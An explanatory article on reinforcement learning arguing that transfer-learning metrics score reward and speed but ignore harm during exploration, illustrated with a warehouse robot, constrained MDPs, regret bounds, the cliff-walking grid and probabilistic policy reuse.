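# The cost of exploratory actions during reinforcement learning, and why transfer methods overlook it

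## Exploration, transfer and two ways to score a learner

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, without being told which action is correct. It tries actions, receives a number scoring the result of each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring the highest total score. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play board games, control robots and change lanes in simulated traffic. Outside a simulator, some of the trials do damage. For example, a robot that starts with no knowledge of shelves may have to hit one before it learns to avoid them.

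Transfer learning, a common remedy for slow learning, reuses what a program learned on an earlier task so that it needs fewer trials on a new one. Fewer trials often mean less damage. However, researchers usually judge transfer by how much reward the program earns and how quickly it learns, and neither measures the damage it does while learning.

### A robot with a new delivery point

In a simple example, a warehouse robot carries boxes from a loading bay to a packing table. The program that controls it is the agent. The robot's state at each moment is its position, its speed and the locations of nearby shelves and people. The agent picks an action, such as driving forward, turning or stopping, and then receives a reward. The reward might be +10 for a delivered box, with a small deduction for every second that passes. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state.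 An episode is one trip, from the loading bay to a delivery or a failure.

Many agents choose between actions using Q-values, which are estimates of the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state. Suppose an agent at a junction rates "turn left" at 6 and "turn right" at 4.5. It turns left, and the trip earns a reward of only 4. The agent then moves its estimate for turning left part of the way towards 4, perhaps from 6 to 5.8, and over many trips the estimates settle. Later rewards usually count for less, because the agent multiplies them by a discount factor (γ, between 0 and 1) for each step of delay.

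Now the manager moves the packing table to the other end of the hall. The agent's old Q-values are still highest for turning left. If it always took the action with the highest Q-value, it might keep turning left for a long time, and might never find the shorter route to the right. It needs exploratory actions, which are taken to find out what they do rather than because the agent currently rates them best. In the simplest scheme, epsilon-greedy, the agent picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the one with the highest Q-value. If ε is 0.1 and a trip involves 50 decisions, about five of them are random.

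An agent that picks actions at random is as likely to accelerate towards the shelf as to take a harmless detour. For this reason, García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe most exploration methods as "blind to the risk of actions". They add that an agent that explores at random, with no outside knowledge, has to visit a bad state before it can label that state as bad. Processing the experience better afterwards cannot prevent that first visit.

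### What transfer is, and how researchers measure it

*Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) defines transfer as using knowledge from one or more source tasks to learn a target task faster than an agent otherwise would. For the warehouse robot, the source task is delivery to the old table and the target task is delivery to the new one. The engineers might copy the old Q-values as a starting point, use the old policy as a teacher that suggests actions, or train the new agent on recordings of past trips. Some of this knowledge, such as how to brake with a heavy load, will fit the new task, but some, such as where to turn, will not. When the old knowledge makes the agent learn worse than it would have from scratch, this is usually called negative transfer.

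Taylor and Stone's survey set out five measures of success:

- Jumpstart records how much better the agent performs at the very start of the target task, before it has learned anything there.
- Asymptotic performance records how much better it performs at the end, once learning has levelled off.
- Total reward records how much more reward it collects over the whole of training, which is the area under its learning curve.
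- Transfer ratio records that extra reward as a fraction of what the agent would have collected without transfer.
- Time to threshold records how much sooner it reaches a level of performance that the researcher fixed in advance.

The transfer ratio needs a formula. If A is the area under the learning curve, then

$$\text{transfer ratio} = \frac{A_{\text{with transfer}} - A_{\text{without transfer}}}{A_{\text{without transfer}}}$$

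so that areas of 1,000 and 500 give a ratio of 1.0. Taylor and Stone warn that the number depends on how the designer happened to set up the rewards. Give both agents an extra point at the end of every episode, for 500 episodes, and the areas become 1,500 and 1,000. The ratio falls to 0.5 although neither agent has changed its behaviour. They found drawbacks in the other four measures as well, and recommended using several together.

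All five measure performance in terms of reward. Later work extended the list but kept this focus. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add the performance reached after a fixed amount of training, the sensitivity of the results to the algorithm's settings, and the amount and quality of source knowledge a method needs. They also redefine the transfer ratio as a ratio of final performances, so transfer ratios from different papers may not be comparable. None of these additions measures harm, although the paper's introduction names driving and health care as fields where the consequences of a wrong decision during exploration may be too severe to accept. A doctoral thesis, *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), likewise describes the common transfer metrics as "generally defined on the reward", and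 adds environment-specific measures where needed.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, identify a family of transfer methods that do aim to make training safer. But they also find that transfer research for driving mainly emphasises learning from fewer samples and converging faster, while training on the target task still generally requires exploration.

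A designer can include harm in the reward by subtracting points for each collision, but the total then depends on the size of the penalty, and a reader can't recover the number of collisions from the total alone. Suppose a delivery earns 10 points and a collision loses 2. One robot makes 50 deliveries with 5 collisions and scores 490. Another makes 60 deliveries with 40 collisions and scores 520, so it has the higher total despite eight times as many collisions. If a collision loses 10 points instead, the first robot scores 450 and the second 200.

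### Cost as a separate signal

The alternative is to record harm separately, as a numerical cost that the agent receives alongside the reward at every step. In the warehouse, the cost could be 1 for each collision and 0 otherwise. It can also be graded, so that it reflects danger before any harm occurs. The driving agent of Huang and colleagues loses reward when it crashes, and separately receives a cost whenever the time gap to another vehicle falls below a safe minimum. The cost rises from 0 towards 1 as the gap closes. With a minimum of two seconds, for example, a car travelling at 30 metres per second with a gap of 30 metres has a time gap of one second and receives a cost of 0.5 at that step.

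The standard formal setting for learning with two signals is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to the work of the mathematician Eitan Altman in 1999. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, the reward and the discount factor. A CMDP adds a cost function and a limit. The problem is to find the policy π that solves

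$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} c_t\right]\le d$$

where r is the reward at step t, c is the cost at step t, and d is the limit. In words: among all the policies whose expected cost stays within the limit, find the one that earns the most. A task with several kinds of harm can have several cost functions, each with its own limit.

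The limit in this definition applies to an average, so a limit of 0.1 collisions per trip permits a policy that crashes on one trip in ten. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also observes that a policy can keep to its budget in expectation and still produce isolated unsafe actions. A stricter version of the problem requires the cost to stay under a limit at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of the force in a robot's joints, where exceeding the limit once can ruin the hardware. They note that such hard limits are difficult to learn and often need an external filter that overrides the agent.

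Second, the formula describes the policy that the designer wants to end up with, but does not by itself limit what happens during training. A common family of algorithms solves the problem by having the agent maximise reward minus λ times cost, where λ is an adjustable weight. The algorithm raises λ when the measured cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. If λ starts low, it rises only after the agent has incurred too much cost, so early exploration may be almost unconstrained. Huang and colleagues likewise point out that constrained optimisation does not necessarily prevent individual hazardous actions early in training, before the agent has reliable estimates of what is dangerous.

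### The period of learning and the finished policy

It follows that there are two objects to score. One is the finished policy, and its score is final performance: how well the policy does once learning and exploration have stopped. Researchers can measure final cost in the same way, by running the finished policy for some episodes and counting the harm. The other is the period of learning itself. Cost during learning is all the cost that the agent incurs on the target task, from the first step of learning to the last:

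$$C_{\text{learning}} = \sum_{k=1}^{N}\sum_{t} c_{k,t}$$

where N is the number of episodes of learning and c is the cost at step t of episode k. Dividing the sum by the number of training steps gives the cost rate, which *SafeDreamer* (2023) reports next to the reward and cost of the finished policy.

Work on safety does not always distinguish safety during learning from the safety of the finished policy. García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as respecting safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes", so a method can qualify even if only its finished policy is safe. Kushwaha and colleagues require safety in both phases. According to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), the metrics in the field's benchmarks either ignore safety during training or give only a general impression of it. The paper proposes counting consecutive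 unsafe steps, since one long run of contact with an obstacle can be worse than several brief touches that add up to the same number of steps.

The theory of reinforcement learning has a parallel pair of terms for lost reward. They come from bandit problems, in which a learner faces the same choice again and again, as a gambler does in front of a row of slot machines. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, set them side by side. Let μ* be the average reward of the best option, let I be the option that the learner tries in round t, and let J be the option that it recommends after n rounds. Then

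$$\text{cumulative regret: } R_n=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(\mu^{*}-\mu_{I_t}\right) \qquad \text{simple regret: } r_n=\mu^{*}-\mu_{J_n}$$

Cumulative regret is the reward lost throughout learning, and simple regret is the reward lost by the final choice. If the warehouse robot has three routes worth 10, 8 and 3 points a trip, and tries each ten times, its cumulative regret is 0 + 20 + 70 = 90. If it then settles on the best route, its simple regret is zero.

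Whether cumulative or simple regret matters depends on who bears the losses. Bubeck and colleagues contrast a trial of treatments for a severe disease with the testing of a face cream. In the medical trial, the test subjects are the patients and every wrong treatment counts, so the aim is low cumulative regret. The maker of the cream tests several formulas before selling one and cares only about the quality of that one, so the aim is low simple regret. Bubeck and colleagues also proved that the two aims conflict, since a stronger guarantee on cumulative regret raises the lower bound on simple regret.

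However, regret does not measure harm. A robot that moves slowly down an empty aisle builds up regret without hurting anyone, while one that takes the fastest route, past a bench where people are working, may have no regret and a high cost.

### When faster learning does more harm

The relation between speed and harm comes down to one multiplication:

total harm = episodes of learning × average harm per episode

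Suppose a robot learns to reach the new delivery point from scratch. It needs 1,000 episodes and averages one collision every ten episodes. A second robot starts with the policy it learned for the old delivery point. It needs only 200 episodes but has one collision in each.

| Learner | Episodes | Collisions per episode | Total collisions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| From scratch | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 |
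| With transfer | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| With transfer, at the break-even rate | 200 | 0.5 | 100 |
| With transfer, at the rate of the first robot | 200 | 0.1 | 20 |

The second robot learns five times faster but does twice as much harm. Its time to threshold is excellent, and its jumpstart may be too, if it delivers more boxes than the novice on the first day. Its finished policy may be just as good as the novice's. The figures are invented but plausible. A novice robot that moves more or less at random may spend its first weeks in the loading bay, where there is little to hit. A robot with a transferred policy starts at full working speed and heads for where a table used to be.

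The bottom row shows why transfer still has a good reputation. If the collision rate stays the same, a fivefold speed-up removes four fifths of the harm. In general, transfer reduces total harm if it shortens learning by a larger factor than it raises harm per episode. With a fivefold speed-up, the second robot does less total harm as long as it collides less than five times as often per episode. Any speed-up meets this condition if the transferred knowledge makes episodes no more dangerous. García and Fernández note that methods which start from a teacher's knowledge often reduce damage indirectly in this way, because they converge quickly and spend less time on random actions. They also say that a good start is not sufficient, because later exploration can take the agent into states the old knowledge doesn't cover, where the probability of damage rises sharply.

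The multiplication also depends on which episodes are counted. Harm per episode usually falls as the agent learns, so the formula needs an average over the whole of learning, not just the last few episodes. The two robots also stop learning at different times. By the thousandth trip, the second robot has made 800 trips with its finished policy, and if that policy still collides once in twenty trips, its total has risen from 200 collisions to 240. Taylor and Stone found that most transfer methods treat time spent on the source task as a sunk cost. Counting only the target task leaves out collisions on the old route in the same way. This is reasonable when the old knowledge already exists, but misleading when a robot still has to be trained on the old route, with collisions, to obtain it. García and Fernández list among the obstacles to using transfer in risky settings that the source task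 cannot always be learned safely.

### Harm that later reward cannot make up for

Adding up collisions makes sense if the robot can make up for each one. It can make up for a dented box or a lost minute by going on to make enough good deliveries. Later deliveries don't make up for an injured person, or for a broken arm on a robot that has no spare. García and Fernández use the term "traps" for situations from which the agent can no longer reach the best policy.

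*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) observes that nearly all work on sequential decisions assumes, explicitly or not, that every error is recoverable. This assumption allows an agent to ignore risk and try everything, because however badly it does at first, "it can always eventually make up for it". The argument fails once a single action can lose an unlimited amount. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one wrong step can't be undone. Some definitions of regret avoid the difficulty by judging the agent only on what it does from its current position onwards. Under such a definition, an agent in Hell is a success, because every action there is equally bad, so whichever it picks is a best one.

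When harm is irreversible, the relevant measure is the probability of finishing learning without causing any. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore multiplies the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, whereas ordinary theory adds up rewards. Suppose the first of the two warehouse robots has a 0.1% chance of an irreparable accident in each of its 1,000 episodes, and the second has a 1% chance in each of its 200. The first finishes learning without such an accident with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%, and the second with probability 0.99^200, or about 13%.

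Neither figure would be acceptable in a real warehouse, and more practice cannot improve them because the practice itself is risky. Plaut and colleagues proved that in general an algorithm in this position either keeps asking a mentor for help or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. They also showed that an agent can avoid both outcomes when the mentor's policy is of a kind that it could learn if there were no catastrophic risk. Its regret and the rate at which it asks for help then both approach zero over time.

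## Cliff walking: an agent that knows the best route and still falls

Cliff walking is an example from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*. In it, the learner that ends up with the better policy does worse during training. Gymnasium, a software library of test environments, includes a version called *Cliff Walking* with the same layout. The grid has 4 rows and 12 columns, with the start (S) and the goal (G) in the bottom corners and ten cliff cells (C) between them.

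```
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
S  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  G
```

The agent moves up, right, down or left, and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it is. Each step earns −1, so shorter routes score higher, but a step into the cliff earns −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The episode then continues until the agent reaches the goal.

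The shortest route goes up one cell, then right along the edge of the cliff, then down into the goal. It takes 13 steps and scores −13. A more cautious route climbs to the top row first, takes 17 steps and scores −17. In the standard version every move works as intended, so the agent falls only if it picks a move that leads into the cliff.

### Two update rules

The textbook uses the grid to compare two learning algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both store a Q-value for each action in each cell, and both act epsilon-greedily. After each step they move the Q-value of the action just taken part of the way towards a target. Only the target differs:

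$$\text{Q-learning: } Q(S,A)\leftarrow Q(S,A)+\alpha\left[R+\gamma\max_{a}Q(S',a)-Q(S,A)\right]$$

$$\text{Sarsa: } Q(S,A)\leftarrow Q(S,A)+\alpha\left[R+\gamma\,Q(S',A')-Q(S,A)\right]$$

Here S is the old cell, A the action, R the reward, S′ the new cell and A′ the action the agent takes next. Sarsa is named after these five symbols. The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the value, and the discount factor γ is 1 in this example. Q-learning uses the value of the best action in the new cell, whether or not the agent takes it, while Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent does take, including any random one.

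Suppose the agent steps right along the edge into a cell seven steps from the goal. The best action there is to continue right, with a value of −7, so the Q-learning target is −1 − 7 = −8. The target stays at −8 even if the agent's next move takes it over the edge.

Sarsa's target is usually −8 as well. But with ε at 0.1, the agent picks a random action one time in ten, and one random action in four is "down". So one time in 40 the next action is a step off the cliff, which has a value of −113 (−100 for the fall and −13 for the trip still to be made). The Sarsa target is then −114. Averaged over the four possible next actions, the value of the new cell is −9.75 under Sarsa and −7 under Q-learning.

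A difference of 2.75 points is small, but it builds up along the edge because each cell's value feeds into the value of the cell before it. Over ten cells it exceeds 25 points, while the detour along the top row adds only four steps. Sarsa therefore learns to keep away from the edge, while Q-learning learns to walk along it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that Q-learning evaluates the greedy policy, which always takes the highest-rated action, whereas Sarsa evaluates the policy the agent actually follows, including exploration.

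The top row is more cautious than necessary. A route along the second row from the top takes 15 steps, and an agent on it falls only if it makes two random downward moves almost in succession. By the same arithmetic, this route scores about a point better than the top row when ε is 0.1. Sarsa's extra caution is probably due to noise, since a single fall can greatly lower its estimates.

Q-learning accounts for danger that comes from the environment and leaves out only the danger that comes from the agent's own random choices. In Gymnasium's slippery version of the grid, for example, the agent sometimes moves at right angles to the direction it chose. It can therefore slip off the edge while trying to go right, and Q-learning lowers the value of "right" to reflect those falls.

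### Scores during learning and afterwards

In the textbook's comparison, both algorithms learn for 500 episodes with ε fixed at 0.1. Once the early mistakes are over, they settle at roughly these levels:

| Algorithm | Score of the learned route without exploration | Average score per episode during learning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Q-learning | −13 | about −50 |
| Sarsa | −17 | about −25 |

Q-learning ends with the better policy but performs worse while learning. A researcher who switches exploration off before testing measures only the final policy. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) notes that researchers frequently do this with Q-learning agents, training them with random actions and evaluating them with ε set to 0.

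The gap remains even with more practice. Van Seijen, Van Hasselt and colleagues (2009), in *A theoretical and empirical analysis of Expected Sarsa*, ran both algorithms on the cliff for up to 100,000 episodes, along with their own variant, Expected Sarsa. It replaces the value of the next action with an average over all possible next actions, weighted by their probabilities, as in the calculation of −9.75 above. Expected Sarsa scored better than Q-learning at every learning rate, both after 100 episodes and after 100,000. According to the researchers, Q-learning at first takes a detour some way from the cliff and then gradually shortens it, so its results during learning get worse as its improving policy brings the agent closer to the edge.

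### Perfect transfer

Now suppose an engineer gives a Q-learning agent the exact Q-values for this grid, as if transferred from an identical source task, and leaves ε at 0.1. No transfer method could supply better values.

The agent heads along the edge from the first episode. In each of the ten cells above the cliff, it steps off with probability 0.1/4 = 0.025. Its chance of falling on one crossing is therefore

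$$1-\left(1-\frac{0.1}{4}\right)^{10}=1-0.975^{10}\approx 0.224$$

After a fall the agent has to cross again with the same risk, and it may fall more than once before it reaches the goal. The average number of falls per episode is 0.224/(1 − 0.224), or about 0.29. The same calculation for other values of ε gives:

| ε | Chance of a fall per crossing | Falls per episode | Falls in 500 episodes |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
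| 0.2 | 40% | 0.67 | 335 |
| 0.1 | 22% | 0.29 | 144 |
| 0.05 | 12% | 0.13 | 67 |
| 0.01 | 2.5% | 0.025 | 13 |

This simplified count assumes that the agent visits each cell on the edge exactly once per crossing, but a random step left makes it visit a cell twice, and a random step up briefly takes it out of danger. The count also leaves out the start cell, where a move to the right leads straight into the cliff. A fuller calculation for ε = 0.1 gives between 0.30 and 0.35 falls per episode, depending on how the agent chooses between equally short routes. With about 17 steps per episode, the average score is around −50, the level at which Q-learning settled after starting with no prior knowledge. Perfect transfer therefore prevents only the mistakes of the first episodes.

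The agent doesn't learn anything from the falls either. Its Q-value for stepping off the edge is already correct at −113, so the target equals the stored value and the update changes nothing. In the cell seven steps from the goal, the Q-values are −9 for "up" and −113 for "down". These values are enough for the agent to explore safely, but epsilon-greedy doesn't use them when it picks a random action, so it picks both equally often.

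This transfer is perfect by every measure taken on the greedy policy. The agent scores −13 before its first episode and after its last, so the jumpstart is as large as it can be, the time to any threshold is zero and the final performance is optimal. A researcher who measured reward with exploration switched on would see about −50 and know that something was wrong. But they couldn't tell from the reward alone whether the missing 37 points came from falls or from 37 wasted steps, so they would need to count falls separately.

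If the engineer gave the same perfect values to a Sarsa agent, it would also start by walking along the edge. Its falls would then lower the values of the edge cells, and it would move to a longer route. With practice, the return of its greedy policy would worsen from −13 to −15 or −17, but the agent would fall much less often.

### Why good knowledge costs reward

An agent whose value estimates are already perfect gains nothing from exploring, but most agents still have something to learn and must take some losses to learn it. Bubeck and colleagues proved a lower limit on these losses for the bandit problems of the previous section, in which a learner chooses repeatedly among a few options.

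Suppose that each option pays either 1 or 0, and that the learner comes with a guarantee: whatever the success rates of the options, its expected cumulative regret after n rounds is at most C·g(n), where g is some function of n, and C may depend on the success rates. Now take any three or more options whose success rates are all different and all below 1. There is then a constant D such that

$$\mathbb{E}[r_n]\;\ge\;\frac{\Delta}{2}\,e^{-D\,g(n)}$$

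where r is the simple regret, the reward lost by the final choice, and Δ is the gap between the best option and the second best. The bound holds for at least one order in which the options could appear. Without this condition, a learner that always picked the third option would refute the theorem whenever the third option happened to be the best. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives a shorter form: simple regret is always at least exp(−C × cumulative regret), for some positive constant C.

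The slower g grows, the larger the bound. The best learners keep their cumulative regret to about the logarithm of n, and with g(n) = ln n the bound becomes (Δ/2)·n^(−D). If D is 1, ten times as many rounds reduce the bound by a factor of ten. If a learner tries all the options in turn, its cumulative regret grows in proportion to n, but its simple regret falls exponentially. If simple regret halves every 100 rounds, for example, it falls about a thousandfold in 1,000 rounds.

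A learner that quickly gives up on options that look bad will sometimes give up on a good one. For example, suppose a delivery robot has two routes and doesn't know at first that route A succeeds on 40% of trips and route B on 50%. The robot has tried A often enough to know its success rate fairly well, and then B fails on its first few tries. The robot cannot tell whether B is a good route with bad luck or a route that never works. If B never works, each further try loses 0.4 deliveries on average compared with taking A. To guarantee low regret, the robot has to limit its losses in that case too, so it must soon stop trying B.

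| Regret allowed if B never works | Tries of B | Chance that B fails every time, though it is the better route |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 5 | 3% |
| 4 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 8 | 20 | 0.0001% |

If B fails every time, the robot settles on A and loses 0.1 deliveries on every later trip. Doubling the allowance squares the chance of this mistake, which is why cumulative regret appears in the exponent of the bound.

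Two routes are enough to show the mechanism, although the theorem itself needs at least three options. Its proof considers the case in which neither the best option nor the worst has given any reward so far. Their records then look the same, so a learner that prefers one of them is right in some orderings and wrong in equally many others. The low-regret guarantee limits how often the learner can have tried either option, so the probability of this case cannot be too small.

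Bubeck and colleagues warn that the theorem is only about large n. They compared trying all the options in turn with UCB, a common low-regret method. UCB adds a bonus to each option's average reward, with larger bonuses for options it has seldom tried, and picks the option with the highest total. In their simulations with 20 options, UCB made the better final choice after a moderate number of rounds, because it soon concentrated on the promising options while the other method spread its tries over all 20. By the time the other method overtakes UCB, the simple regret of both is usually too small for a computer to register. A short training run can therefore have both low regret and a good final choice.

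Later work found the same conflict in more complex problems. *Instance-optimal PAC Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (2022) covers bandits in which the best option depends on the situation, as the best treatment depends on the patient. On some of these problems, an algorithm with the best worst-case regret needs nearly the square of the smallest possible number of trials to identify the best policy. If the most efficient method needs 1,000 trials, this algorithm needs close to a million. *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design* (2026) studies learners that choose several options at once, and looks for methods that cannot do better on either aim without doing worse on the other.

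*Beyond No Regret* (Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson, 2021) gives a reinforcement learning example with three states. From the starting state, the better action leads to state 2 with a small probability p and otherwise to state 1. The worse action always leads to state 2. The agent has to learn what to do in both state 1 and state 2. A low-regret agent nearly always takes the better action, so it sees state 2 in only a fraction p of its episodes. An agent that deliberately takes the worse action can learn about state 2 in every episode. If p is 0.01, the low-regret agent needs about 100 times as many episodes to learn what to do in state 2.

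Now suppose state 2 is the dangerous one, where an inexperienced agent does damage. Both agents need about the same number of visits to learn how to behave in it. The cautious agent has fewer accidents per episode but takes far more episodes to learn, so it may not have fewer accidents in total.

### Reducing exploration over time

The cliff calculation keeps ε at 0.1, but engineers commonly start with a high value and lower it as the agent learns. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, even Sarsa then converges to the values of the best policy, provided that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and its policy becomes greedy in the limit. On the cliff, both algorithms would end on the 13-step route and stop falling.

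Lowering ε over time prevents most falls for an agent with perfect values. Suppose ε is 0.1 in the first episode, 0.05 in the second, and 0.1/k in episode k. By the simplified count above, the agent falls fewer than two times on average in 500 episodes, instead of 144. If ε is 0 from the start, the agent never falls.

But this works because the values are perfect, and the agent has no way of knowing that they are. Suppose the target task differs from the source task only in having a door in the wall to the left of the start, which leads straight to the goal. Moving left was a wasted step in the source task, so its transferred Q-value is −14, against −13 for the usual route, and the agent will find the door only through a random move. Even with a learning rate of 0.1, a single try raises the value of "left" to −12.7, the highest in that cell, and the agent then has no reason to go near the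 cliff.

With ε fixed at 0.1, the agent needs about 40 attempts on average to find the door, where an attempt runs from the start to either the goal or a fall. It is almost certain to find the door within 500 episodes. With the shrinking schedule, the chance that it hasn't found the door by then is over 80%.

A lower fixed ε doesn't help here, because it makes falls and discoveries rarer by the same factor. The table also includes a second door, two cells above the start. The agent needs two random moves to reach it, one to leave its usual route and another to go through the door.

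| ε | Attempts to find the door beside the start | Falls before finding it | Attempts to find the door two cells above | Falls before finding it |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 40 | 9 | 1,600 | 360 |
| 0.01 | 400 | 10 | 160,000 | 4,000 |

For the door beside the start, the agent falls about the same number of times before finding it at either value of ε, but takes ten times as long at the lower value. For the other door, reducing ε increases the total harm. Reaching that door requires two particular random moves in a row, and the chance of this is proportional to the square of ε, while the chance of a fall is roughly proportional to ε itself. Reducing ε tenfold therefore means a hundred times as many attempts, each with about a tenth of the risk, so the agent falls about ten times as often in total.

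*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* shows in simulation that exploration can hurt or help. On a cliff grid, agents with ε at 0, 0.1 and 0.2 did worse the more they explored, and even the agent with ε at 0 converged to an optimal policy. In another environment, with a low-reward goal and a high-reward goal, agents that explored were more likely to discover the better goal, while an agent that didn't could get stuck going to the worse one. So whether random exploration does more good than harm depends on the task, and an agent that has just received its knowledge from another task does not yet know which kind it is in.

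Lowering ε changes how often the agent explores, but not where it explores. An agent that made random moves in any direction except towards the cliff could search for both doors without falling. Guarantees that hold during learning, such as those of the SOOPER method in a later section, depend on restricting exploration in this way. In the grid, how well this restriction works depends on how accurately the agent knows where the cliff is.

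The agent's knowledge of the best route can also be wrong. Suppose the cliff in the target task is one row higher, so that it covers the ten cells of the old edge route. The agent climbs one cell, turns right because that action has the highest Q-value, and falls. One fall lowers the value of that move enough for the agent to climb further next time. In the row above, however, "right" and "down" have equal old Q-values in every column, and "down" now leads into the cliff. Depending on how it breaks these ties, a Q-learning agent falls between one and eleven times before it has a safe route, even with ε at 0. None of these falls comes from an exploratory action, because the agent always takes an action it rates as best.

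## Policy reuse in a grid of rooms: faster learning with collisions left uncounted

The cliff agent started with exact Q-values, and its task was the same as the old one or very close to it. An engineer with a real robot is more likely to have several old policies and be unsure which one suits the new task. Fernández and Veloso proposed policy reuse, a transfer method for that situation, in *Probabilistic Policy Reuse in a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2006). They tested it on a simulated robot in an office building where the walls stay in place and only the destination changes. With a suitable old policy, the robot learned much faster. However, their score treated hitting a wall as a short delay, so the experiment could not show whether the robot hit fewer walls or more.

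### An old policy, a new policy or a random move

The agent keeps its old policies unchanged and learns a new set of Q-values for the target task, starting from zero. At each step it follows an old policy, takes the action that its new Q-values rate highest, or takes a random action. It then updates the new Q-values with the Q-learning rule from the cliff example. Q-learning works here because it lets the agent learn one policy while following another.

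Two parameters set the odds. The agent follows the old policy with probability ψ, and otherwise acts epsilon-greedily on its new Q-values. In their experiments, Fernández and Veloso start ψ at 1 in each episode and reduce it by 5% after every step. They also tie ε to ψ, so that the two fall together. (They use ε for the probability of the greedy action. Here, as in the earlier sections, it is the probability of the random one.) The three probabilities at any step are then

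$$P(\text{old policy})=\psi \qquad P(\text{random action})=\psi(1-\psi) \qquad P(\text{new policy})=(1-\psi)^2$$

| Step of the episode | Old policy | Random action | New policy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 15 | 49% | 25% | 26% |
| 30 | 23% | 17% | 60% |
| 70 | 3% | 3% | 94% |

Over a full episode of 100 steps, the agent takes about 20 actions from the old policy, 10 at random and 70 from the new policy. The old policy first moves the robot across the building, most of the random moves come in the middle, and the new policy chooses the last moves. This order makes sense because the reward is at the goal and spreads backwards through the Q-values, so the agent learns the last few steps first.

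In *Learning domain structure through probabilistic policy reuse in reinforcement learning*, a longer account of the method, Fernández and Veloso (2013) contrast it with methods that run a stored routine until a stopping condition is met. Their agent makes a new decision at every step, so nobody has to specify when a routine should begin or end.

### Choosing which old policy to reuse

So far the agent has one old policy. If it has a whole library, an algorithm named PRQ-learning chooses among them. At the start of each episode, the agent picks either one of the old policies or the new policy. If it picks an old one, it uses the three-way scheme above. If it picks the new one, it acts greedily for the whole episode. Afterwards it updates a running average of the discounted reward it has earned with that choice, which Fernández and Veloso call the gain, W. The probability of picking policy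 j is

$$P(j)=\frac{e^{\tau W_j}}{\sum_{p} e^{\tau W_p}}$$

The parameter τ starts at 0, where every policy is equally likely to be chosen, and rises by 0.05 per episode, so differences in gain increasingly affect the choice.

One such run in the 2013 paper had four old policies, of which only one was useful. That policy reached a gain of about 0.15, while the other three stayed below 0.05, so the agent came to prefer it. Meanwhile, the agent's new Q-values were improving, and by episode 500 the new policy had a gain above 0.3. τ was 25 by then, so the formula gave the new policy a probability of about 97% of being chosen, and the agent had almost stopped using the library.

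No human has to say which old policy is relevant, but the agent finds out that a policy is useless only by running it on the target task, where it may do damage. A more recent method, *FAST* (2025), instead compares images and written descriptions of the tasks at intervals during training, and considers an old policy only if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

### Results on the grid

The building is a grid of 24 by 21 cells with 15 rooms. The robot starts each episode in a random position and can move north, east, south or west. Each move covers one cell, plus or minus a random error of up to 0.2. If a move would take the robot into a wall, the robot stays where it is. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, and an episode ends at the goal or after 100 steps. Fernández and Veloso ran 2,000 episodes per learner and averaged the results over ten runs.

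They scored each learner by its average gain over all the episodes so far:

$$W=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\sum_{h}\gamma^{h}r_{k,h}$$

where K is the number of episodes, r is the reward at step h of episode k, and γ is 0.95. Since the only reward is the 1 at the goal, an episode that takes h steps contributes 0.95^h. A robot that reached the goal in 31 steps every time would score about 0.2.

| Learner | Average gain |
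|---|---|
| From scratch, always greedy | rises slowly to almost 0.1 |
| Reusing the policy for a goal in the same room | above 0.15 after 100 episodes, about 0.2 after 400 |
| Reusing another similar policy | above 0.1 after 200 episodes, about 0.15 after 500 |
| Reusing either of two policies for very different goals | below 0.05 |
| PRQ-learning, with one similar policy in the library | above 0.1 after 500 episodes, above 0.25 at the end |

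The fourth row shows negative transfer. Fernández and Veloso report that learning with these two policies was worse than starting from scratch. The likely reason is that ψ returns to 1 at the start of every episode. Even in its two-thousandth episode, the robot spends its first dozen or more steps heading for the wrong part of the building, and then has to find its way back within the time limit. PRQ-learning avoids this because it can stop using an old policy altogether. When its library held only dissimilar policies, it did about as well as the greedy learner that started from scratch.

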